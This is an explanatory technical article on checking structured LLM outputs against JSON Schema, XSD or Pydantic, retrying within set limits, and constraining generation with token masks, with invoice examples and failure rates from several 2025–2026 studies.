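# Schema validation and bounded retry for structured language model outputs

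## What schema validation and bounded retry are

Schema validation with bounded retry is a way to get data from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in a form that a program can use. A developer specifies the exact form an answer must take. Ordinary code then checks each answer against that specification and, if the check fails, calls the model again, up to a fixed number of times. Modular's *Structured outputs*, a page in an engineering handbook, lists common uses such as extracting names and figures from documents, moderating content, and letting a model choose which function another program runs next.

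An LLM produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short string of characters, often a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same request can therefore give two different texts, and an early difference affects everything after it because each step depends on the text so far. For example, a request for an invoice in JSON may return text that starts with a curly bracket on one call and with "Here is the invoice" on the next. Developers can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, but it is not always available. Verma (2026) called nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 for *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, and the endpoints for the GPT-5.6 family, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused the parameter.

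A person can read either reply without trouble, but a payment program looks up a field named `total` and passes the number on, so a friendly sentence in front of the data, or "about €515" in place of the number, will break it. Formats such as JSON and XML solve this by naming each value and marking where it starts and ends. Structured output is output that a model writes in such a format for a program to read. Getting it reliably can take up to half of the time that engineering teams spend connecting LLMs to older systems, according to the company .txt in JSON Schema (2025), a post on the JSON Schema project's blog. The figure comes from the company's own interviews, and the company sells a remedy, so it is best read as a bad case.

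### An invoice in two formats

Suppose a supplier, Marsh & Sons, sends an invoice dated 14 March 2026 for copier paper at €480.00 and delivery at €35.00, with a total of €515.00. The model's job is to turn it into a record. In JSON a correct record looks like this:

```json
{
  "vendor": "Marsh & Sons",
  "date": "2026-03-14",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "line_items": [
    {"description": "Copier paper", "amount": 480.00},
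    {"description": "Delivery", "amount": 35.00}
  ],
  "total": 515.00
}
```

And in XML:

```xml
<invoice>
  <vendor>Marsh &amp; Sons</vendor>
  <date>2026-03-14</date>
  <currency>EUR</currency>
  <line_items>
    <item><description>Copier paper</description><amount>480.00</amount></item>
    <item><description>Delivery</description><amount>35.00</amount></item>
  </line_items>
  <total>515.00</total>
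</invoice>
```

The receiving program needs all five fields, a date in year-month-day order, numbers for the amounts, and a currency from a closed list of EUR, GBP and USD. Here are four ways for the model to get the JSON version wrong, with dots standing for the parts that do not change:

    Wrapped in a markdown fence
    ```json
    {"vendor": "Marsh & Sons", "date": "2026-03-14", "currency": "EUR", ..., "total": 515.00}
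    ```

    Date missing
    {"vendor": "Marsh & Sons", "currency": "EUR", ..., "total": 515.00}

    Currency outside the list
    {"vendor": "Marsh & Sons", "date": "2026-03-14", "currency": "Euro", ..., "total": 515.00}

    Wrong total
    {"vendor": "Marsh & Sons", "date": "2026-03-14", "currency": "EUR", ..., "total": 551.00}

A markdown fence is the pair of triple backticks that chat interfaces use to display code. JSON syntax does not include these marks.

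| Output | Does it parse? | Does it obey the schema? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown fence | No | The check never runs | Yes |
| Date missing | Yes | No | Yes, but incomplete |
| Currency "Euro" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Total of 551.00 | Yes | Yes | No |

The one record with a false value is the only one that passes. These cases are invented, but real outputs can also be accurate and still break a schema. Verma's schema required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter. For an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which matches the name but breaks the rule.

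### Well-formed, valid, true

XML has long had precise terms for the first two questions. *Extensible Markup Language (XML) 1.0 (Fifth Edition)* (Bray, Paoli and colleagues, 2008) requires a well-formed document to have exactly one outermost element and properly nested tags. It also forbids a bare ampersand in ordinary text, which is why the vendor's name appears as `Marsh &amp; Sons` in the XML record. A stray `&` is a fatal error, after which a conforming XML reader must not continue passing data to the application in the normal way, so one character in the vendor's name makes the whole invoice fail. JSON has no rule about ampersands, but a missing closing bracket or a markdown fence makes the text just as unreadable to a strict parser.

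A valid document meets further conditions on top of being well-formed, and a schema is where a developer states them. For JSON the usual language is JSON Schema, itself written in JSON. This is a schema for the invoice:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "required": ["vendor", "date", "currency", "line_items", "total"],
  "properties": {
    "vendor": {"type": "string"},
    "date": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
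    "currency": {"enum": ["EUR", "GBP", "USD"]},
    "line_items": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "required": ["description", "amount"],
        "properties": {
          "description": {"type": "string"},
          "amount": {"type": "number"}
        }
      }
    },
    "total": {"type": "number"}
  }
}
```

The `required` line catches the missing date, and the `enum` line, which lists the permitted values, catches "Euro". Keywords can accept more than one might expect. Under JSON Schema (2020), the type "integer" covers any number with a zero fractional part, so 515.0 is an integer. The date pattern above checks only for digits and hyphens, so it would accept 2026-99-99.

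*JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a schema as a description of a set of JSON documents. A validator tests whether a particular document belongs to that set. A keyword may accept or reject a document only on the basis of the schema and the document itself. If the schema requires the total to be a number, the validator accepts 551.00 but cannot check it against the supplier's actual invoice.

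The draft is not yet meant for adoption, and JSON Schema (2026) describes it as little more than an edit of the 2020-12 version. The 2020-12 version is still the latest published one, though it never became an official internet standard.

XML's counterpart is the XML Schema Definition language (XSD). Gao, Sperberg-McQueen and colleagues (2012), in *W3C XML Schema Definition Language (XSD) 1.1 Part 1*, added something that bears directly on the wrong total: assertions, which are rules that can relate one field to another. Saxonica's *Assertions on Complex Types* has an example that requires a date of birth to come before a date of death. For the invoice, the assertion would be

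```xml
<xs:assert test="total = sum(line_items/item/amount)"/>
```

and a total of 551.00 would fail it, since the items add up to 515.00. JSON Schema can do a little in this direction. It can make one field's rules depend on another field's presence or value, but it has no keyword for adding up numbers. Developers who work in JSON therefore tend to put such rules in application code.

In Python the common tool for this is Pydantic, a library in which a developer declares the record as a class, with a type for each field, and attaches functions that check it. Pydantic's *Validators* distinguishes field validators, which look at one value, from model validators, which look at the whole record. The documentation's example of the latter compares a password with its repetition. The invoice version is much the same:

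```python
@model_validator(mode="after")
def total_matches_items(self):
    if self.total != sum(item.amount for item in self.line_items):
        raise ValueError("total differs from the sum of the line items")
    return self
```

The amounts should be exact decimals here, because in ordinary floating-point arithmetic 0.10 plus 0.20 does not equal 0.30, and a correct invoice could fail the check. When a check fails, Pydantic raises an error containing the developer's message, the rejected value and its type, and, for a field validator, the field's name. The loop described below can pass that text back to the model.

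Pydantic's validation rules differ slightly from JSON Schema's. In its default mode, which Verma used, Pydantic converts types where it can and ignores extra fields, so a total written as the string "515.00" passes Pydantic but fails the JSON Schema above. Pydantic validators can also use outside data supplied by the program, such as the text of the original invoice, which JSON Schema keywords are not allowed to do.

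A rule that compares fields catches records that contradict themselves, but it misses errors that leave the fields consistent. If the model misreads the delivery charge as 53.00 and gives a total of 533.00, the figures add up and the record passes. The rule will also reject a correct record if the invoice adds tax below the line items, because the items then don't add up to the total.

### The loop

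With the parser and the validator in place, the loop itself is short.

```
function get_record(request, schema, retry_limit):
    for attempt in 0 .. retry_limit:
        text = generate(request)
        record, error = parse(text)
        if no error:
            error = validate(record, schema)
        if no error:
            return record
        request = prepare_retry(request, text, error)
    report failure with the last error
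```

The retry count starts at zero, so a limit of 2 allows three attempts, the original call and two validation retries. Suppose the first attempt comes back inside a markdown fence, so parsing fails and the schema check never runs. The second attempt parses but fails validation because the currency is "Euro". The third is the correct record, and the loop returns it. The loop stops at the first output that passes, so it would also have returned a third attempt with the incorrect total of 551.00, unless the validator included the rule about the sum.

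The `prepare_retry` step can leave the request unchanged or add the rejected output and the error message to it. Verma's experiments used the second option. The prompt contained the schema, Pydantic checked the reply, and each failure triggered another call with the validation error appended, up to a limit of three retries.

Verma compares the check to a contract between software components. A programmer can fix an ordinary component that returns bad data, but the application can only call the model again, so any information from the check has to go into the next request. Retries are limited because each call takes time and tokens and may not produce a better output. *Retry Logic with Tenacity*, from the documentation for Instructor, a Python library for structured output, warns against a retry rule with no stop condition because it could run forever.

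Retries can be limited by tokens as well as by number of attempts. Instructor accepts a token budget, which it checks after a failed validation and before the next request. A single long reply can still exceed the budget, and Instructor returns that reply if it is valid. When the attempts run out, Instructor raises an exception that includes a history of the failed attempts. The calling program then has to handle the failure, which is better than receiving bad data that looks valid.

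### Validation retries and network retries

Calls to a model also fail for reasons unrelated to the text. The provider may refuse a request because the customer has sent too many (HTTP status 429), its server may fail (status 500), or the connection may drop. The provider's client library, or SDK, usually resends these requests automatically. A validation retry happens when the network call succeeds and a complete reply arrives, but the application's validator rejects it. The SDK does not resend the request in this case because the call itself produced no error.

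Transport retries and validation retries are easy to confuse, partly because both settings are often called `max_retries`. In Instructor's documentation, `max_retries=2` on the OpenAI or Anthropic client means two resends after a transport failure, while `max_retries=2` on the extraction call means two validation retries. If a request gets a 429, then a reply with invalid JSON, then a 500, then valid JSON, the client has sent four HTTP requests, but the validation loop has made only two attempts. If the 429 never clears, an SDK with two retries stops after three HTTP requests, and the loop has made one attempt without receiving a reply. With both limits at 2, the maximum is nine HTTP requests, three for each of three attempts. The actual number can be lower, so a developer who needs it has to count requests at the HTTP level.

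The sensible settings also differ. For rate limits, Instructor suggests five attempts, with waits that grow to a minute or two. For validation errors, it suggests two or three attempts, with waits of at most ten seconds. Waiting helps when a service is overloaded, but it doesn't stop a model from repeating an invalid value such as "Euro".

### Where the loop came from

Several open-source Python libraries packaged the loop in 2023. One was Guardrails, created by Shreya Rajpal. In a May 2023 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Guaranteed quality and structure in LLM outputs*, she said that when she was building LLM applications in late 2022, she could control the model only through the prompt, by adding capital letters and exclamation marks and hoping they worked. Guardrails let her specify the output, enforced that specification in code, and asked the model again when an output failed. An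 early release page called this "pydantic-style validation".

Its specifications used an XML dialect named RAIL. Rajpal said that XML let her give a single field a description, a validity rule and a response to failure. Guardrails AI's *Use Guardrails via RAIL* describes several responses, including asking the model again, fixing the value with code, dropping the field and returning nothing. Another is to log the failure and continue, which passes the invalid value to the next program.

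Instructor added its version on 8 September 2023, in a code change by Jason Liu. The accompanying page, *Reasking When Validation Fails* (2023), describes how the library kept the earlier messages, added the model's rejected reply, and then added a request to correct the errors, with a list of them. The page suggests that what others were calling "self-critique" or "self-reflection" in AI could be treated as validation errors with clear messages and handled with techniques programmers already had.

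LangChain, a widely used toolkit for LLM applications, had a parser built on Pydantic in its documentation by the same month (LangChain, 2023). Another of its classes, described in LangChain's *RetryWithErrorOutputParser*, sends the original prompt, the failed output and the error to a model for another try. That class is now in a package named `langchain_classic`, and LangChain's *Output parsers* recommends function calling instead, a feature through which many models return structured data directly. Providers also now enforce schemas during generation through constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the schema. Verma argues that the loop still stays in place, because support for schema features varies between implementations and rules such as the one about the invoice's total need checking afterwards.

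## How often outputs fail the schema

The failure rate depends on whether it is measured over first attempts, all attempts, or requests. Suppose a program asks a model for 100 invoice records and the validator rejects 20 of the first replies. If one retry each repairs all 20, the program makes 120 attempts, of which 20 fail. The failure rate is 20% of first attempts, 17% of all attempts, and 0% of requests. If the same 20 invoices instead fail every time, under a limit of 3 retries, the program makes 160 attempts, of which 80 fail. The first-attempt failure rate is still 20%, but half of all attempts fail and 20 invoices have no record.

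Many programs chain several calls, each using the record from the one before. If one call runs out of retries, the whole run stops. The share of runs that finish therefore shows how reliable the program is, while the first-attempt rate is usually more useful for comparing models.

### One study, three denominators

Verma measured all of these on the same data. In each run, a model answered one question through three calls. It listed the people, places and organisations in the question and gave each an identifier, then collected facts about them, then wrote an answer with a confidence score. Each call had its own Pydantic schema, and the next call began only after the previous record passed validation. The questions came from HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and FinanceBench, which asks about companies' financial filings. All runs used prompt-only mode,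 so nothing enforced the schema during generation. The prompt asked for JSON alone, without markdown fences.

Across nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, the validator rejected 1,126 of 3,997 attempts (28.2%), including 704 of 2,896 first attempts (24.3%). Retries repaired nearly all of the rejected records, so only 25 of the 973 runs (2.6%) failed.

Claude Haiku 4.5's failure rate varies the most with the denominator. The validator rejected all 475 of its first attempts and 66.1% of its attempts overall, but 142 of its 166 runs finished, so only 14% of runs failed. Including the attempts in failed runs, it made 9.4 attempts per finished run, where three would have been enough without errors.

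Haiku also accounts for 878 of the 1,126 rejections, so the overall rejection rate of 28.2% is largely due to that one model. Without Haiku, the overall rate is 9.3%. The unweighted average of the nine models' rates is 16.7%.

The table gives each model's results under the standard schemas. The total of 3,997 attempts also includes runs with two altered versions of those schemas, discussed below.

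| Model | First attempts rejected | All attempts rejected | Runs finished | Most common failure, with its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 66.1% | 142 of 166 | Markdown fence, 72.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.0% | 21.4% | 82 of 82 | Markdown fence, 61.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.0% | 16.0% | 70 of 70 | Schema returned in place of data, 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.3% | 15.7% | 50 of 50 | Length limit broken, 64.3% |
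| GPT-4o mini | 11.9% | 13.6% | 69 of 70 | Pattern broken, 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.6% | 5.3% | 84 of 84 | Pattern broken, 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 84 of 84 | Length limit broken, 76.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.3% | 4.1% | 85 of 85 | Pattern broken, 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 3.5% | 82 of 82 | Pattern broken, 88.9% |

For most models, the failure rate over all attempts is slightly lower than the first-attempt rate because most retries succeed. For GPT-4o mini it is higher because some records failed repeatedly.

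The low rates are based on few failures, 9 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14 for GPT-5.6 Terra. Verma's 95% interval for Sol is 1.6% to 5.7%, so the order of the bottom four rows means little. Low rates also add up over a chain of calls. Sol's 9 failures occurred in 82 runs, so up to 11% of its runs needed a retry.

Failure rates also depend on the questions and the documents supplied with them. With the same schemas, the validator rejected 1.2% of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts on HotpotQA and 10.9% on FinanceBench. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 1.9% and 6.2%.

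All this makes it hard to use the round figures for prompt-only JSON that circulate on engineering blogs, such as 8 to 15% or 15 to 20%. They tend to come without traceable data, and without a specified model, schema and denominator, Verma's table could support almost any number between 4% and 100%. Verma made the calls in August 2026, so the table may not hold for newer models.

### What the failures look like

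Verma used a program to give each of the 1,126 rejected outputs one label. The program first checked the raw text for a markdown fence, prose before the JSON, or a reply that repeated the schema. If it found none of these, it took the label from Pydantic's error. Seven kinds of failure occurred, and the examples on the right adapt them to the invoice.

| Failure | Count | Share | On the invoice |
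|---|---|---|---|
| Markdown fence | 681 | 60.5% | The record sits between triple backticks |
| Length limit broken | 263 | 23.4% | A description runs past its maximum length |
| Pattern broken | 126 | 11.2% | The date reads 14/03/2026 |
| Schema returned in place of data | 38 | 3.4% | The reply lists the fields an invoice must have, with no invoice in it |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% | "Here is the invoice" comes first |
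| Value outside the list | 8 | 0.7% | The currency is "Euro" |
| Text that does not parse | 1 | 0.1% | The reply is empty |

The single empty reply, from Claude Sonnet 5, had used exactly its limit of 4,096 output tokens, so truncation is the likely cause.

No output had a value of the wrong type, such as a word in place of a number, and only one lacked a required field, though a programmer might expect both kinds of failure. The schemas also contained rules that compare fields, for example that a stated count must equal the number of items in a list. None of the 2,875 attempts that reached those rules broke them. This result is limited because counting up to eight items is easier than adding up an invoice, and because outputs that failed an earlier check were never tested against these rules.

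The prompt included every rule except the pattern for identifiers cited in the final answer. Four attempts broke that rule, including the last three attempts of the one GPT-4o mini run that never finished.

Each output gets one label, and a fence takes precedence, so the table undercounts other errors in fenced outputs. When Verma removed the fences from all 681 fenced outputs and validated them again, 48.0% passed. Of the rest, 327 broke a length limit, 26 broke a pattern and one lacked a field. This brings the total number of length violations to 590, more than twice the 263 in the table. Of the two models that produced fences, Haiku had a further error in 54.7% of its fenced outputs and Sonnet 5 in 9.8%.

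Stripping fences before parsing changes the measured failure rate. For Haiku, it would lower the first-attempt failure rate from 100% to 45%. Studies differ in whether they strip fences, which is worth checking before comparing their numbers.

A single rejection rate is most misleading for the models in the middle of the table. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o had 13.6%, 15.7% and 16.0% of their attempts rejected, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. GPT-4o mini mostly wrote identifiers that broke the pattern, and Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote too much text. GPT-4o mostly returned the schema itself, but only in the last of the three calls, where 29 of 70 first attempts failed this way. A developer might reword the identifier's description for GPT-4o mini, raise a limit for Sonnet 4.6 and rewrite one call's prompt for GPT-4o, but each change would do little for the other two models.

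These types of failure also do not become steadily less common with each model generation. Verma never saw a GPT-5.6 model return the schema in place of data. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no markdown fences in 502 attempts, while fences caused most of the newer Sonnet 5's failures. Sonnet 5 failed about equally often on both sets of questions (21.6% and 21.1%), but fences caused 81% of its failures on HotpotQA and only 25% on FinanceBench, where overlong text and pattern violations were more common.

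The labels deserve some caution because Verma wrote the labelling program and was the only person who checked it. When Verma labelled 100 outputs without seeing the program's labels, the two sets of labels matched on 69. More than half of the mismatches were length violations, which are hard to confirm by eye but can be settled by a character count. The rejection rates don't depend on the labels, because Pydantic alone decided which outputs passed.

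### How much of the rate comes from the schema

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed mostly on length, and Verma used it to test how much the schema contributed to the failures. The schema allowed 250 characters for a coverage note and 400 each for a fact and the answer. Eighteen outputs exceeded these limits, all by 100 characters or fewer. Eight notes had 251 to 315 characters, nine answers had 417 to 500, and one fact had 480.

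Verma then validated the 178 outputs already on file against a schema with limits of 1,000, 800 and 1,200 characters. Failures fell from 28 to 10, or from 15.7% to 5.6%. All 18 outputs that had failed on length now passed, the 10 with pattern, list or prose errors still failed, and no output that had passed before now failed. Because the text was identical in both checks, only the limits can explain the difference. A fresh set of 324 attempts under the looser schema had a failure rate of 7.4% and no length failures.

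For an invoice, a ten-character limit on `description` would reject an accurate record for "Copier paper", which has twelve characters. The limit may still be right if the accounting system has a ten-character column. The test shows that roughly two thirds of this model's failures came from numeric limits chosen by the schema's author, so a schema with different limits would have produced a different failure rate.

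Loosening a rule only helps if outputs break that rule. The standard pattern for identifiers required a lower-case first letter and set a maximum of 31 characters. Verma allowed more kinds of characters for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but kept the maximum length. Failures from identifiers that began with a digit, like the street address in the previous section, fell from four to none, while failures from overlong identifiers rose from four to ten. The counts are very small and the runs were not matched, so the rise may be chance. Pydantic reports both problems as a broken pattern, so someone reading only the error label could easily relax the wrong part of the rule. Stating the maximum length separately would avoid this.

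These results cover models from two vendors and schemas written by one author. The questions were the first records in each dataset, at most 50 from HotpotQA and 30 from FinanceBench, rather than a random sample. Failure rates for other work need to be measured separately.

### Large schemas and long outputs

The records in that pipeline have three or four top-level fields, but business documents can need hundreds. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) gave six models 35 PDF documents and asked them to return each document's contents as JSON under one of five schemas, which had between 12 and 369 fields. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all older than the newest ones in Verma's study. The prompt included the schema, and each model processed each document once.

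Of the 210 outputs, 107 (51%) were schema-valid. Gemini 3 Flash did best with 25 of 35, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 with 21 each, Sonnet 4.5 with 15, GPT-5 with 13 and Opus 4.5 with 12. No model produced a valid output on the 369-field schema for quarterly and annual company filings. Turning on the providers' schema enforcement lowered the overall valid share to 37%.

The 103 failures were of five kinds:

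- In 41 cases the reply was empty. GPT-5 accounted for 22 of these, GPT-5.2 for 14 and Gemini 3 Pro for 5.
- In 31 cases the JSON had a comma before a closing bracket, as in `"total": 515.00,}`. JavaScript accepts this and a strict JSON parser doesn't. Only Claude and Gemini models did it, mostly on the 369-field schema.
- In 20 cases the Anthropic API refused the document because it exceeded a limit of 100 pages. This removed all ten credit agreements for both Claude models.
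- In 9 cases the JSON broke off before the end.
- In 2 cases the input was too long for the model.

The 22 refusals for page count and input length don't measure a model's ability to write JSON. Without them, 107 of 188 outputs (57%) were valid. In all five kinds of failure, the output did not arrive or did not parse, whereas complete records that broke a schema rule were common among Verma's smaller records.

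The empty replies are the least understood. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that the models fail silently once a task passes some level of complexity. Truncation could also produce an empty reply, as it probably did for Sonnet 5 above, if a model reaches its token limit before writing any visible text.

The five schemas differ in size, depth and length of output, where depth means how many levels of objects and lists sit inside one another:

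| Documents | Fields in schema | Depth | Average list items per document | Average tokens in the correct output | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports results | 12 | 6 | 20 | 3,416 | 27 of 30 |
| Credit agreements | 13 | 3 | 16 | 883 | 40 of 60 |
| Research papers | 16 | 5 | 310 | 25,366 | 14 of 36 |
| Résumés | 31 | 4 | 44 | 3,222 | 26 of 42 |
| Company filings | 369 | 4 | 182 | 24,418 | 0 of 42 |

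All 20 failures on credit agreements were page-limit refusals, so every output that a model wrote for them was valid. The deepest schema, for sports results, had a 90% success rate. Ferguson and colleagues attributed this to repetition, because a results table nests age groups, events and athletes in the same way throughout. Research papers have almost as few fields but long reference lists, and only 39% of those outputs were valid.

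Longer outputs should fail to parse more often. If every token had the same small, independent chance *p* of making the whole document unreadable, an output of *n* tokens would parse with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, an output of 900 tokens would parse 91% of the time and one of 25,000 tokens 8% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and truncation only happens once an output reaches its limit, but both also make longer outputs more likely to fail. In this model, nesting adds little risk because a nested record needs only a few more brackets than a flat one.

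The effect of the number of fields is harder to separate from that of length. Ferguson and colleagues call the number of fields the dominant predictor of failure in one place and the volume of output in another, and five schemas are too few to separate the two. They also give conflicting lengths for the correct output for a company filing, about 24,400 tokens in the comparison above and about 2,900 in their list of individual documents. If the larger figure is right, length alone could explain why no filing succeeded. If the smaller one is right, the filings needed far less text than the average research paper and still did worse, so having 369 distinct fields must itself make the task harder.

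### When the format is almost trivial

In *UNPREDICTABENCH*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can imitate random processes such as dice rolls. They gave each model 448 problems, 100 times each, and asked for one value or a short list between double curly braces. When a reply was unusable, they sent the same prompt again, up to five times. The share of calls that needed at least one retry is therefore the first-attempt failure rate for a very simple output format.

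| Model | Calls needing a retry, text and code problems | Calls needing a retry, real-world problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| Mistral Large (2512) | 0.00% | 0.47% |
| GPT-4o | 0.05% | 0.63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.91% | 0.90% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.16% | 1.73% |
| Mercury-2 | 13.56% | 14.60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68% | 18.20% |
| Ministral 3B | 1.12% | 26.67% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.90% | 29.93% |
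| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.94% | 68.60% |

The real-world problems include working out which of two data packets arrives first in a simulated network. Small models struggled with these problems, while the largest had almost no trouble. Size made little difference on the text and code problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mercury-2, a model that generates text by diffusion instead of token by token, did far worse on them than much less capable models. Abaskohi and colleagues call this a quirk of format adherence. On a third group of problems, which required a shuffled list, no model needed a retry in more than about 2% of calls.

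Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.41 attempts per usable value on the text and code problems, although only 11% of its calls needed a retry. Those calls must therefore have averaged between three and four extra attempts, which suggests that certain prompts failed repeatedly while most never failed.

The failure count includes refusals and values that the problem did not allow, such as a negative number of events, as well as format errors. It may also miss some badly formatted replies, because GPT-4o mini tried to extract the value when ordinary parsing could not find it.

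### Model size and prompt wording

*LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) compared 22 models under five prompting strategies on turning text into JSON, and found that prompting strategy mattered more than model size. The right strategy made smaller and less reliable models produce valid structure more often, but it also led to more semantic errors.

Two details limit what this shows about prompts. Verma points out that four of the five strategies also switched on a format setting in the software that ran the model, so the effect mixes wording with enforcement. Tenckhoff and colleagues also extracted the JSON from any surrounding text before checking it, so a markdown fence, the most common failure in Verma's data, would not count as a failure.

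Verma varied only the prompt wording, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The standard prompt forbade code fences, yet 49.0% of attempts had one. The rate was 33.9% with a harsher prompt, which used capital letters and warned that the program would reject any reply starting with backticks. It was 25.0% with a prompt that included one correct and one incorrect example. The overall rejection rate was 64.9% for the standard prompt, 52.4% for the harsher one and 50.0% for the one with examples.

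Valid outputs rose by less than fences fell because many fenced outputs were also too long. With examples in the prompt, unfenced outputs that were too long rose from 14.4% to 22.7% of attempts. Counting fenced outputs as well, the share that was too long barely changed, from 37.8% to 36.9%. The trial was small and not matched question by question, so it can't rank the prompts. It does suggest that asking more firmly for the right format still leaves many failures.

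### JSON, XML and other formats

All the rates so far are for JSON or something simpler. Two related studies allow a comparison with XML, but both use a score that needs explaining. *StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) set 50 tasks for each of several text formats, such as describing a scientific article with a title, two authors and a year. Parsing counted for 20% of an output's score and the share of expected fields it contained counted for 80%, so a score of 70 does not mean that 30% of outputs failed.

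All 12 models scored lower on XML than on JSON. GPT-4o scored 99.4 on JSON and 70.3 on XML, GPT-4.1 mini scored 99.3 and 77.1, and Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, scored 91.0 and 71.2. The six open-weight models scored even lower on TOML, a configuration file format, averaging 8.6 compared with 75.8 for the six commercial models.

These models are now old, but *Are LLMs Ready for TOON?* (Masciari, Orlando and colleagues, 2026) reused the method on eight open-weight models: GPT-oss 20B and 120B, Gemma 3 in three sizes, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B. It reported the two parts of the score separately. On average, 99.0% of JSON outputs parsed, compared with 98.5% each for XML and YAML. However, JSON outputs contained only 80% of the expected fields, YAML outputs 85% and XML outputs 46%.

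So models write well-formed XML about as reliably as well-formed JSON, at least for short records, but the XML matches the requested structure less often. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which can penalize a reasonable XML record. XML can hold the same value in more than one way. For example, the invoice's currency could be an element, `<currency>EUR</currency>`, or an attribute, `<invoice currency="EUR">`. Similarly, a rule that checks for the amount at `line_items[0].amount` fits the JSON invoice, but in the XML invoice the amount is one level further down, inside an `item` element. In a real application the XSD schema would specify which form to use. Neither study checked outputs against an XSD schema, so neither gives a rate of schema-valid XML.

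Masciari and colleagues also tested TOON, a newer format that aims to use fewer tokens than JSON. The models had no built-in knowledge of TOON and relied on instructions in the prompt. Only about 63% of TOON outputs parsed, and higher-capacity models did much better. On the combined score, which runs from 0 to 1, Gemma 3 4B scored 0.78 with JSON and 0.05 with TOON, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.81 with JSON and 0.82 with TOON.

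In the same measurements, the average XML output took 473 tokens against 296 for JSON, about 60% more, because every XML element needs a closing tag. If long outputs fail more often, as they did for research papers and company filings, large XML records should fail more often than the same records in JSON, but the records in both studies were too short to test this.

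## Generation restricted to the schema, and where failures remain

Most of the failure rates in the previous section come from prompt-only mode. Under constrained decoding, software around the model works out at every step which tokens could still lead to a schema-valid record and lets the model choose only from those. This prevents errors such as a markdown fence or a missing date if the software can enforce the schema and the model finishes its output, but both conditions fail often enough to matter.

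### One field, step by step

The currency field permits three values: EUR, GBP and USD. Suppose the model has written the invoice record as far as the opening quotation mark of that field:

```
{"vendor": "Marsh & Sons", "date": "2026-03-14", "currency": "
```

Before generation began, the software compiled the schema into an automaton. This is a set of states, each with a list of the characters that may come next and the state each character leads to. The part of the automaton for this field has eight states.

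| Written since the quotation mark | Characters that may come next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | E, G, U |
| E | U |
| EU | R |
| G | B |
| GB | P |
| U | S |
| US | D |
| EUR, GBP or USD | Closing quotation mark |

The model writes tokens, which can be several characters long, so the software checks each token in the vocabulary by following its characters through the automaton. `EUR` passes, and so does `E`, because it begins a permitted value. `Euro` fails at its second letter, because only a capital U may follow the `E`, and `€` fails at its first character. The software records the results in a mask, a list with a 1 for every permitted token and a 0 for every forbidden one.

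The model then computes its probabilities as usual, and the software multiplies each one by the mask. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the software divides each by their sum. If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t* and *m*(*t*) is its entry in the mask, the new probability is

*p*′(*t*) = *m*(*t*) *p*(*t*) / Σ *m*(*u*) *p*(*u*)

where the sum runs over all tokens *u* in the vocabulary. With some invented probabilities, the step looks like this:

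| Token | Model's probability | Mask | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `EUR` | 0.55 | 1 | 0.917 |
| `Euro` | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| `€` | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| `E` | 0.02 | 1 | 0.033 |
| `USD` | 0.02 | 1 | 0.033 |
| `GBP` | 0.01 | 1 | 0.017 |
| Other tokens, all forbidden | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The permitted tokens had a total probability of 0.60, so the probability of `EUR` rises from 0.55 to 0.55/0.60, or about 0.92. The software then draws one token at random from the new probabilities. In prompt-only mode, this model would have started to write "Euro" 30% of the time and failed validation, but here it can't. If the draw gives `EUR`, the next token has to begin with the closing quotation mark. If it gives `E`, the next has to be `U` or `UR`.

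*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure as a loop that updates the constraint with the text so far, computes the mask, runs the model, applies the mask and samples a token, stopping if that token is the one that ends the text. The mask also applies to the end token and forbids it until the outermost bracket has closed, so the model cannot stop in the middle of an invoice.

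The mask depends only on the schema and the text so far. When the model reaches the total, 515.00 and 551.00 are both numbers, so both get through. (Whether masking also changes which values a model picks is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### Which rules a mask can enforce

Value types, field names and closed lists take little computation to enforce. So do required fields, because the model writes fields in a fixed order. JSON Schema doesn't specify an order, but OpenAI's models follow the order of the schema, and Anthropic's write the required fields first and then the optional ones. If a required date field comes right after the vendor field, the model can only continue with the date once it has finished the vendor, so it cannot leave the date out.

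Simple text patterns also take little compute to enforce, because they translate directly into automata. The invoice's date pattern matches ten characters and needs eleven states. A stricter pattern that limits months to 01 through 12 would need only a few more.

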